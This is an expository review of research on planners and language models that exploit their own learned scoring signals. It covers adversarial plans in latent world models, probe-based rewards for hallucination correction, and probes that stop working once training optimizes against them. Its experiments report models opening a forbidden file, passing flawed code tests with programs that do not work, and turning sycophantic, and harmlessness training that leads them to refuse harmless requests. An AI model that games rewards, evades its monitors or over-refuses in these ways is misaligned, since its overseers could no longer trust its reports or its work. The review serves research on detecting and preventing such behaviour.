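The first three scores use only the model's forecast, and none of them exceeded 0.63. The predicted cost was bound to do badly because the planner had already driven it down for every plan. The distance to the training data failed because the planner pushes the predicted end state toward the latent state of a real picture, so a successful search ends at a normal-looking state whether or not the actions would really lead there. The predicted end states were as close to the training data as a real frame is for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall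 and for 95% of them on Cube.

On Wall, adversarial plans often use actions larger than any in the training data, but on Cube only 3% of their actions fall outside the training range. The Cube plans combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicts incorrectly, so limiting individual actions would not exclude these plans.

### Reading the actions back from the forecast

Unlike an image made to fool a classifier, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues used this in their round-trip check. They trained a small network, an inverse-dynamics model, on real recordings to estimate the action that connects two consecutive latent states. During planning, this network estimates what actions would produce the predicted states. If its estimate differs from the planned actions, the forecast is inconsistent with the plan.

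On Wall, any five small steps with the same sum bring the agent to roughly the same place, so the network can recover the sum from a pair of states but not the individual steps. On TwoRoom, a network trained to predict the sum explained 96% of its variation on held-out data, while one trained to predict each action did no better than always guessing the average. The check therefore compares sums. If a block of five actions adds up to 10 units to the right, but the network estimates 5 units from the predicted states, the residual is (10 − 5)² = 25.

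The planner adds the average residual *r*(*a*) to its predicted cost:

new cost = predicted cost + β × (σ<sub>cost</sub> / σ<sub>*r*</sub>) × *r*(*a*).

The two σ values are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the residual over the current round's candidates. Dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tian and colleagues tuned β on problems separate from the test problems.

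The penalty only has to be larger for an adversarial plan than for a genuine plan for the same problem, by enough to offset the higher score the model mistakenly gives the adversarial plan. It does not have to identify adversarial plans across all problems.

With the check, the success rate of CEM's final plan on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. CEM's success rate also rose from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. MPPI had the largest gain in success of any planner, from 56% to 94% on Wall with JEPA-WM. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

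All seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more improved with the penalty, five of them significantly. The other six did not improve significantly, and some did worse. CEM on PushT with JEPA-WM fell from 67% to 52%, and CEM on PointMaze with DINO-WM fell from 100% to 92%. It therefore makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before adding the penalty.

The check is also a learned network, and the planner now optimizes against it. On Wall, success with the check was 76% after 30 rounds but 65% after 60. Tian and colleagues do not investigate this decline. The search may have started finding plans that exploit errors in both the world model and the check.

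### A labelling error in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to the recordings used to train the model. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the agent's position. CEM's adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

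The validation loss, the model's prediction error on recordings held back from training, looked normal. Those recordings probably contain the same mismatch, so the model could predict them well and still be wrong about the simulator. The search found the error because it pursued any plan with an overly favourable forecast.

To confirm the cause, the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions. With corrections from the simulator, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. With positions read from the images instead, its success rate was 85% and its adversarial rate 3%. On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning gave 42% success with the original labels and 84% with corrected labels, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

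The round-trip check reached 76% without any correction to the labels, and the difference from 82% was not statistically significant. The check can detect errors that were not specified in advance, as long as they make the planned actions inconsistent with the predicted states. It would miss an error that distorted both in the same way.

### Other remedies

Tian and colleagues tried several simpler remedies for CEM on the same problems.

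| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM, stopped at a round chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| CEM, actions clipped to the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| CEM with a check on each action | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Early stopping helps on Wall, but the search goes wrong at different times on different problems, so no single stopping point suits them all. Clipping reduced the adversarial rate on TwoRoom from 7% to 1% but also lowered the success rate, so it removed useful plans too.

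A common defence in reinforcement learning is to train an ensemble of world models and penalize plans on which their forecasts disagree. Tian and colleagues combined the released predictor with four retrained ones and reached 61% on Wall. An ensemble can only flag errors that its members do not share. If the retrained predictors learned from the same faulty positions, they would have made much the same mistake, and their forecasts would have agreed.

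The check on each action comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which introduced reading actions back from predicted states during planning. The paper reports gains on all six tasks and with all four world models it tested. For example, success on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a target pose, rose from 76% to 88% with LeWM. The method assumes that two consecutive states identify the action between them. Where they identify only a sum of actions, comparing individual actions penalizes some good plans. In Tian and colleagues' tests with replanning on Wall, this comparison lowered success from 88% to 76%.

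In *ACID*, the unmodified planner using LeWM succeeded on Reacher 76% of the time with 300 candidates and 68% with 30. Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of 47% for the same model and task. The two results are compatible because *ACID* varied the number of candidates and let the agent replan after executing each plan, while Tian and colleagues followed the rounds of one search.

Replanning hides much of the problem. On Wall, CEM with replanning succeeded on 88% of the problems without the check and only 89% with it. The released procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and the second plan can recover from a bad first one. Replanning works here because the agent observes where it ended up, which corrects the forecast. Replanning would not help a mouse standing next to a yellow block that its readout scores as cheese, because the new observation would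 score highly too.

Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes artificial noise from recorded trajectories, and penalized any plan that it changed substantially, treating such plans as unfamiliar. In a simulated running task, this penalty raised the average return of a CEM planner from 10,955 to 12,967, although results varied widely between runs. They also tested a gradient-based planner, which calculates how small changes to its actions would alter the predicted score and repeatedly adjusts the whole plan to raise that score. It failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it. Boney and colleagues worried that the planner could exploit weaknesses in the added network too. They argued that the autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns the direction toward familiar trajectories rather than a score for familiarity.

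Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found a similar contrast between planners. On PointMaze, the gap between predicted and true cost grew steadily as a gradient-based planner optimized, while CEM had almost no gap. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' adversarial rate of 0% for CEM on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that CEM is not reliably safe on other tasks.

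Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the world model. In the first, which addresses plans that lead to unfamiliar states, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator, and trained the model on what happened. This raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%, below CEM's 92%, and made no difference on PushT or Wall. In the second, they slightly altered the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict correctly from the altered data. This raised the gradient-based planner's success by 16 to 34 percentage points on the four tasks scored by success, and to at least CEM's level on each. They conclude that the model's coverage of unfamiliar states is not necessarily the cause of the gap. The predicted cost also has to change smoothly as the actions change, so that a gradient-based planner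 does not get stuck where the forecast is misleading.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) also changes the training, by teaching the model to compare the results of actions the agent took with those of actions it did not take. Real planning error was lower in tests on LeWM and another world model.

A different remedy leaves the world model alone and gives the planner better candidates. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated ant in a maze, with a planner that took up to 90 gradient steps. Averaged over 720 saved situations, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the amount by which the model underestimated the true error almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

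They then tested how well the same model ranked plans from different sources. In each of 300 situations, they executed eight plans from one source and compared the results with the model's ranking. The model ranked the best plan first 27% of the time for recorded action sequences, 22% for plans from a network trained to propose routes to a given goal, and 12% for plans from the long gradient search, which is what random guessing would achieve.

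The model's evaluations were therefore useful only for plans that had not been optimized against it. Using the model to choose the best of 100 learned proposals, with no further optimization, gave an average true error of 20.2, lower than after any amount of gradient search tested. This fits Turner's argument that an agent with good proposals needs to select less aggressively and so is less exposed to its own errors. The agent in these experiments does not reflect on its thinking, so the benefit comes from the proposals alone.

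### How close this comes to self-exploitation

Tian and colleagues varied the search budget, held everything else fixed, and judged the results with a simulator that had no part in choosing the plan. As in retargeting, their planners optimized a score computed by their own networks. However, six of the thirteen combinations showed little exploitation, and the experiments differ in other ways from retargeting at a concept.

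The planner's target is a particular picture, which gives the search a real latent state to aim at. A probe for a concept such as "touching the cheese" would not provide such a state, and it would also have to learn the boundary of the many situations the concept covers. The adversarial rates measured with goal pictures may therefore be too high or too low for a planner that maximizes a probe's score.

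Tian and colleagues traced the cause of failure only on Wall, where the error was in the forecast rather than the readout. The agent ended in the wrong place, and the distance formula correctly gave that place a high cost once the network received an observation of it. They did not trace the causes on the other tasks, including Reacher, where CEM failed on 47% of the problems it had previously solved.

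*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) shows that the readout can also be the weak part. In TwoRoom, a reproduction of LeWM with the same CEM settings (300 candidates, 30 survivors and 30 rounds) reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. The problem was the distance between latent states, which stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart and shrank slightly beyond about 120 units. The planner could therefore lower its cost by moving away from the goal, and in 26 of the 37 failures the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. The forecasts did not cause the failures, since they remained informative up to 75 steps ahead and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead.

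Singh then changed only the readout. A linear probe could recover the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly, and planning by the distance between these decoded positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. A small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames reached 98%. On the weights originally released for LeWM, the probe did better than the small network, with 70% success against 34%. That model's forecasts were less accurate, and Singh found that a first version of the small network, trained only on real frames, made errors 74% larger on imagined states than on real ones. Adding imagined states to its training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

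A readout can therefore be accurate on every real state and still fail on the states a planner scores. The study used one environment and one training run per model, and it did not vary the number of search rounds. It shows that a linear readout can work well as a planner's target, but not how much optimization the readout would withstand.

A researcher can also separate the two kinds of error by replacing the learned model with a perfect one. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares planning with a learned model and with the real simulator on sixteen robot tasks. Failures that remain with the simulator cannot come from the learned model's forecasts. The paper also finds that a world model can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined trajectory, so an experimenter who sets distant goals may mistake a lack of guidance for exploitation.

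In all these experiments, engineers added the search after training. The world models learned to forecast recorded trajectories, and no planner used them during training. A network that developed its own search during training would have acted on its own forecasts and received feedback when they were wrong, so it might contain fewer errors that its search could exploit. Agrawal and colleagues' first method gave a world model roughly this kind of feedback, but it improved planning on only one of three tasks.

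## Experiments that optimize language models against their own internal signals

The planners in learned world models were given an image of the desired outcome as their goal, but no image can show a true statement or a harmless answer, so researchers have to train a probe for concepts like these. Language models make this practical because a researcher can fit a probe to their activations for some property of a text, such as whether a claim in it is true, and then optimize the text for the probe's score.

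The language models in these experiments have no hand-written planner. Some experiments optimize with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and the search budget is the number of training steps. Others use best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, and the budget is the number of candidates.

These experiments also involve no forecast, because a plan *a* is now a text that the model has already written, and a network reads the finished text before the probe scores it. The forecast error therefore drops out of the earlier decomposition, and any remaining error in the score comes from the readout *c*. For a concept like truth, this includes error from the network's own false beliefs. If the network has learned the wrong year for a battle, a probe may give a high score to a sentence with that year.

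### When a model grades itself in words

Researchers first studied this problem in models that give their ratings as text. In iterative self-refinement, a language model writes a text, rates and comments on it as a judge, and then revises it to earn a better rating. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used this loop to edit essays. The judge's ratings diverged from human judgement, although the model's weights never changed. The severity of the divergence depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and the judge shared.

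The same network wrote the texts and rated them, so a flaw in its judgement could affect both. But a model's activations may contain a better judgement of a text than its written rating does, and the experiments with probes rely on this possibility.

### Turning a probe into a reward

A probe can take over from an expensive judge in three steps:

1. The model writes many texts, and a slow but careful grader labels each one.
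2. Researchers run a copy of the model over the labelled texts, record its activations, and train a probe to predict the labels.
3. During optimization, the copy reads each new text, and the probe's score replaces the grader's verdict.

The copy can use the model's current weights or stay frozen at its starting weights. During training, the score can rise because the texts change or because the activations for the same texts change. Freezing the copy rules out the second. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate tasks, gives this reason for taking its probe reward from a frozen model. It also tests an ensemble of probes, so that the generator does not overfit to the quirks of a single probe or produce tasks on only a few topics.

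Training can still optimize the texts against a frozen copy of the network. If some unusual wording makes the copy misjudge a false claim, training can make that wording more common.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The model answered about 20,000 questions written to elicit long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history.

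Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the verifiable claims from each answer and checked them with web searches. It labelled 23% of about 5 million claims as unsupported, or roughly 15 per answer.

Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes on activations from the original Gemma, with its weights frozen. Two form a monitor. One marks which words make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the system shows the claim to the model again in a separate exchange and prompts the model to maintain, correct or retract it. The other two probes supply the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions.

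The untrained model tried to correct 48% of its false claims, but only 15% of those corrections succeeded. It retracted another 13%, and 69% of those retractions were right, because admitting uncertainty is easier than supplying the correct fact.

Training ran for 360 steps. The model wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, the frozen copy processed them, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. Several rules limited the probe's influence on training. The frozen model also checked whether each reply was readable and specific, and replies that failed received either no reward or a small penalty. The team capped the probe's score at 0.95, so scores above that brought no extra reward. A KL divergence penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself.

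Training also needed a rule to balance retractions and corrections. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor caught, up from 13% at the start, while successful corrections fell from 4% to 3%. The team had included a weight that lowers the reward for retractions whenever they exceed 40% of replies. By step 360, successful corrections had reached 17% and proper retractions 36%.

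### Where the 58% comes from

Combining the monitor, the trained model and best-of-32 sampling reduced hallucinations by 58%. A false claim counts as removed if the model later corrects or retracts it properly, and the figure subtracts cases where the model wrongly withdraws or changes a true claim.

Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts. The trained model wrote 10% fewer false claims even when the system did not change its answers. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections and retractions themselves contributed the remaining 13 points.

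Much of this reduction does not depend on optimizing against a probe. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and inserted replies. Fine-tuning the model directly on the graded replies achieved 39%, although the team evaluated only one such run. Training on the probe reward and selecting among 32 candidates therefore added about 27 percentage points over the untrained model with the monitor.

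Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, while the probe rewards cost about $3,800.

### Increasing the number of candidates

Best-of-*n* sampling tests the probes more directly, because the model stays the same while the search budget grows. Prasad and colleagues drew 256 replies to each flagged claim from the untrained model, then selected one using either the reward probes or the model's own written ratings of its replies from 1 to 10.

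The table gives the share of correctly flagged false claims that the chosen reply properly corrected or retracted, averaged over three runs.

| Candidates | Chosen by the probes | Chosen by the model's written rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 30.7% | 21.8% |
| 64 | 32.3% | 21.9% |
| 256 | 34.5% | 21.8% |

Prasad and colleagues report a final difference of nearly 15 percentage points, though their published runs average about 13. By either figure, the activations contain information about a reply's quality that the model does not express when asked for a rating.

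The written rating barely helps beyond eight candidates. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained the model on its written ratings, and it hallucinated more. They attribute this to the ratings being poor at separating good replies from bad ones, but they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment under comparable conditions. Optimizing a model's written opinion of its own work also worked poorly in the essay experiments.

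The success rate with the probes was still rising at 256 candidates, so there is no sign of self-exploitation in this range. But pure best-of-256 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats, less than half of what the gold-score experiments reached. A reply with a rare, large scoring error would seldom turn up among 256 candidates.

The selection rule weakens the search further. The system first picks the action found in most candidates, and then the highest-scoring reply with that action, so it usually selects by score from fewer than 256 replies.

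### Side effects and the authors' caveat

A model can reduce its hallucinations in undesirable ways, for instance by saying less. Prasad and colleagues checked for several of these:

- The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. With corrections inserted, the number fell to about 59.
- Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The largest drop was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU.
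- In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 508 times.
- The reward probes selected replies about equally well whether they read the frozen model's activations or the trained model's.

In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a bad early correction derailed the rest of the answer. For example, the model wrongly denied knowing of a real court case the user had asked about, then repeatedly wrote about the case and retracted what it had written.

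Training also had a less visible effect on true claims that the monitor flags by mistake, about one per answer. The model kept 37% of them before training and almost none afterward, correcting or retracting the rest. The reward used one probe for corrections and another for retractions, but none for rightly keeping a claim. The researchers trained both probes only on replies to false claims, so a reply that "corrects" a true claim is off-distribution and could score well. This is the closest the study comes to self-exploitation. The overall figure of 58% is already net of this damage, which is small because 88% of the monitor's flags on the trained model's answers were correct.

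Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the results. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes learn to reward it and the final grade counts it as a success. The team reviewed more than 500 labels by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely, but the grade is not an independent check.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. They add that further optimization could plausibly change this.

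### Penalizing a forbidden shortcut

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used a probe's score as a penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, the model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file in the model's environment gave the exact target, but the instructions told the model not to open it. Solutions that took fewer attempts earned more reward, so the model could earn more by opening the file.

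Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then changed the reward by subtracting a probe's score for forbidden actions. The model then almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file.

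Two comparisons suggest that the probe's content mattered. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no effect. Discarding the runs in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

The environment shows whether the model opened the file, so this measurement does not depend on another model's judgment. But it covers only that shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also earn full reward by learning that pattern, and such solutions count as honest in these figures.

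The effect carried over to a new task. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models chess puzzles along with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles, and the model trained without a penalty opened it in 99%. The models trained with a probe penalty each opened it in at most 0.4%.

### A direction from the model or from a frozen reader

On the chess puzzles, models penalized with a direction in their own activations solved 48% to 60% honestly, while models penalized with a direction from a frozen reader solved 71% honestly. On the number puzzles, the models penalized with the frozen reader's direction did only as well as the best of the others.

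Fel and colleagues call the reader a frozen base model, but their description of the set-up names it as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger network than the one they trained. Its advantage could therefore come partly or wholly from understanding the text better, rather than from being frozen. A probe on a different network also cannot detect whether the trained network exploits its own internal signals.

Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers are a closer test, because the frozen reader was a copy of the model's own starting weights. They trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. The reward was the probe score alone, and a separate penalty kept the model's outputs close to those of the original. The probe direction was the difference between the average activations for harmful answers and for safe ones. They either recomputed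 it on the current model after every update or took it once from the frozen copy.

They compared these rewards with an earlier method that trains directly through the probe, so training can change the activations the probe reads as well as the text. The table gives a judge's harm score (0 to 1) on held-out harmful requests, the share of unseen harmless requests the model still answered, and how well the original probe could tell harmful from safe answers after training.

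| Model | Training signal | Harm score | Harmless requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Directly through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Reward, model's own direction | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral | Reward, frozen direction | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Directly through the probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
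| Llama | Reward, model's own direction | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama | Reward, frozen direction | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

Both rewards almost eliminated harmful answers, and the source of the direction made little difference to harm or to the original probe. Mistral answered a larger share of harmless requests with the model's own direction, while Llama did so with the frozen one. Those differences could be due to chance, since each setting was run only once.

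The models with near-zero harm scores also refused harmless requests more often. For each model, Fel and colleagues reported the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original's usefulness and answered at least 80% of a separate set of harmless requests. Several of the reported versions answered exactly 80%, so a stricter limit would probably have led to higher harm scores.

Longer training made the answers worse. Even with the frozen reader, they turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harm scores. The reward rose while the quality of the text fell, as in the theory of over-optimization, but this is not clearly self-exploitation. A repeated refusal is harmless, so the readout may have measured the concept correctly. The reward was based only on harmlessness, which would be a problem even with a perfect probe.

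### What the original and refitted probes could still read

Researchers often want to use the same probe to train a model and to monitor it afterward, but optimizing a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Fel and colleagues therefore tested the original probe on each trained model, then trained a new linear probe on the same layer to see whether the concept was still readable there.

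On the number puzzles, the original probe started with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and on permitted actions) of 0.98. When training could act directly on the activations that the probe reads, its accuracy fell to 0.57 after 150 updates, close to guessing. When the probe's score was used only as a reward for what the model wrote, the original probe's accuracy was still 0.87 to 0.90. A new probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

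The harmfulness experiments showed the same pattern. After 50 updates of training directly through the probe, the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a new probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. In a 400-update run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones, but a refitted probe still worked.

A new probe needs fresh labels from the trained model, so refitting does not help someone who relies on the old probe without knowing it has failed. Similarly, if a planner is retargeted at its own concept and the readout that defines the goal has drifted, the planner will pursue whatever now scores highly on the old readout, even if the network still represents the original concept elsewhere.

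A readout applied to one text at a time can also miss a trait that the model learns from many texts together. Fel and colleagues found this limitation when they studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user too readily. Training on preference comparisons made the model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, yet a judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Filtering out suspicious examples or adjusting the rewards of individual answers was no better than training less, but penalizing how strongly the model's preferences depended on the sycophancy direction worked. After training with this penalty, the original direction's AUROC had fallen from 0.98 to 0.93, and a refitted probe was still perfect.

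### How a model's judgement of correctness changes under a flawed reward

In all these experiments, the internal signal was the target of optimization. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, instead optimized models for an external reward with known flaws and measured what happened to their internal judgement. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that a program could trick. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, showed which programs really worked.

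In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Around step 164, the model began to exploit the flawed tests frequently, writing programs that passed them but almost entirely failed the complete ones.

At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about the same set of programs and scored whether it could judge a program's correctness, predict what the flawed tests would accept, and describe a way to exploit the difference. These abilities passed a fixed threshold at steps 27, 47 and 103, well before exploitation became frequent. Probes on the activations detected each ability a few steps earlier. The researchers built those probes from step 200, late in training, using labels that other models gave to the model's answers, so the probes' small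 lead over the direct questions is weak evidence about which came first.

The abilities also persisted when exploitation became rare. At about step 180, the team began using the complete tests to reward a copy of the model. Exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but when questioned, the model still showed all three abilities on about 73% of the fixed exploits. After 80 steps, the team restored the flawed tests, and exploitation became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low rate of exploitation is therefore not good evidence that a model has lost the ability to exploit its reward.

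To test whether the internal signals affect behaviour, the team removed the corresponding directions from the activations. Exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, more than when the team removed random directions, and general coding accuracy barely changed. Ordinary failures increased, so removing the directions did not simply turn exploits into working programs. These results come from programming tasks in which the experimenters had planted flaws.

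The most useful result for retargeting is that the model's judgement of correctness improved while its programs got worse. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of the fixed exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the program did not solve the task. A reward based on the model's judgement at step 40 would have accepted most of these exploits, whereas one based on its judgement at step 200 would have rejected most of them, at least before any optimization against it. A designer who freezes a copy of a model to read its concepts therefore also has to decide when in training to freeze it.

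## Checking independently whether an outcome has the concept

A check can reveal that a planner is exploiting its own concept only where the check and the readout make different mistakes. In the hallucination study, for example, Gemini's grades could not reveal mistakes that the probes had learned from Gemini's labels.

Suppose that 20% of the outcomes a planner reaches are exploits, which the readout scores high although they lack the concept. Suppose also that the check never rejects a genuine success. The measured exploit rate is 18% if the check misses 10% of the exploits, but only 6% if it misses 70%, which makes the planner look fairly safe.

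Real checks also reject some genuine successes. If *p* is the true share of exploits, *m* the share of exploits that the check misses, and *f* the share of genuine successes that it wrongly rejects, the reported rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

When the true exploit rate *p* is 20% and the false-positive rate *f* is 5%, the check reports 22% if its miss rate *m* is 10%, and 10% if *m* is 70%. An experimenter who knows *m* and *f* can solve for *p* and recover the 20% from either report. But she needs the value of *m* for optimized outcomes, which may rise with the search budget. Suppose there are no false positives. A weak search produces 10% exploits and the check misses 10% of them, while a strong search produces 30% and the check misses 70% of them. The check reports 9% both times, even though the exploit rate has tripled.

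### Why agreement on ordinary examples is not enough

Two judges can agree on almost every ordinary example and disagree on most optimized ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier that had a 0.94% error rate on a standard test. They started from random pixels and kept the random changes that raised the network's confidence in a particular digit. Within 50 rounds, every run had produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The images look nothing like digits to a person.

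A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with noise. Images built from regular patterns fooled it more effectively. After 5,000 rounds, the network's median confidence in these images was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. One image that it classified as a starfish contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but a person who hadn't seen the label would not have called it a starfish.

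Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others. In ordinary photographs, those features nearly always appear with the object, so a test on photographs cannot show whether the network has learned the object or just the features. The search produces the features without the object because it optimizes only the score.

People notice these errors because they do not make them, but a second network may make the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues optimized images to fool one network, then gave them to another with either different random starting weights or a different architecture. Some images got at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others fooled only the one they were made for. A second network used as a check would have caught only some of the exploits.

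*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces research on this transfer of adversarial images to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. *Almost for Free* (2026) fitted small image filters to one of three classifiers and found that they generally fooled the other two as well. But *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen network. An experimenter therefore has to measure a second network's miss rate on her own optimized outcomes, using a better check, rather than look it up.

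### Six checks in order of independence

The table runs from the check least likely to share the readout's errors to the one most likely to.

| Check | Main cost | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true state | Building the environment; each check is then almost free | Facts that the simulator stores, such as positions or opened files |
| Planted concept defined by a rule | Designing the rule and training a network on it | Artificial concepts with a sharp boundary |
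| Physical measurement | Laboratory time and materials for every outcome | Properties of real objects, such as whether a protein dissolves |
| Human judges | Paid time for every outcome | Concepts that people can recognize when they see them |
| Separately trained network | Another model; each check is cheap | Almost any concept with labelled examples |
| Second probe on the same network | A few minutes of training | Whatever the original probe could learn |

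In a toy world, the simulator's record is true by definition, but errors can enter when the concept is translated into stored variables. For example, a check that counts the mouse as successful whenever it is within one square of the cheese will accept a mouse on the wrong side of a wall. A simulation of a real process, such as a drug binding to a protein, is a model with its own errors. Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, warn that physics simulations can admit trivial, unwanted solutions that score well.

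They propose a concept defined by a rule instead. An Ehrlich function scores a sequence of letters by how completely it contains several hidden patterns, each a set of letters at fixed spacings. The score is the product of the fractions of each pattern completed. With two patterns of four letters, a sequence that has three letters of one pattern and all of the other scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. A coarser version gives credit only for each two letters completed, so the same sequence scores 0.5. Any sequence with a forbidden pair of neighbouring letters scores minus infinity.

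The designer can make Ehrlich functions as hard as she likes. A standard genetic algorithm failed to solve some of them after more than 500 million evaluations, yet every one has a solution with a perfect score. If a planner ends at an exploit, then, the reason cannot be that no genuine solution existed. An experimenter could train a network on sequences labelled by the rule, fit a probe to its activations, let a planner search for high probe scores, and check the results against the rule. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses Ehrlich functions to test optimization under constraints. The drawback is that a concept learned from clean labels may be easier or harder to exploit than one a network has learned from human writing.

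Laboratory tests revealed one of the clearest cases of exploitation outside image recognition. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, researchers used AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. They repeatedly altered random sequences to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that they would fold into a well-defined structure, then tried to produce 150 high-confidence designs in bacteria. Almost none dissolved in significant amounts, and none of the few that were marginally soluble had both the intended assembly and the intended shape. The researchers suspected that the search had produced the protein equivalent of adversarial images. They kept the predicted shapes but used a different network to generate new sequences for them. *AlphaDesign*, which presents a later design method, calls this kind of redesign crucial to success with AlphaFold.

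A laboratory test can also be inconclusive. In a protein-design study by the AI company Anthropic, one of 16 target proteins clumped together during the tests, and neither of the two contract laboratories could get an interpretable reading. Anthropic excluded the 120 designs for that target. Counting them as failures would have overstated the exploit rate, and dropping them without saying so could have hidden a problem, so unreadable outcomes need a separate line in the results.

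When laboratory tests are too expensive, a formula that uses none of the scoring network's output can partly replace them. *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers Targeting the IL-23 Cytokine* (2026) describes 972 designs, none of which came close to the required score for binding to the target. The score came from AlphaFold, so the researchers also measured the contact surface of the 20 top-ranked designs of this type that had saved structures. None matched even the weakest of their lead candidates in contact area or hydrogen bonds. Such measurements can show that a design lacks the contacts it needs to bind, but they can't show that it does bind.

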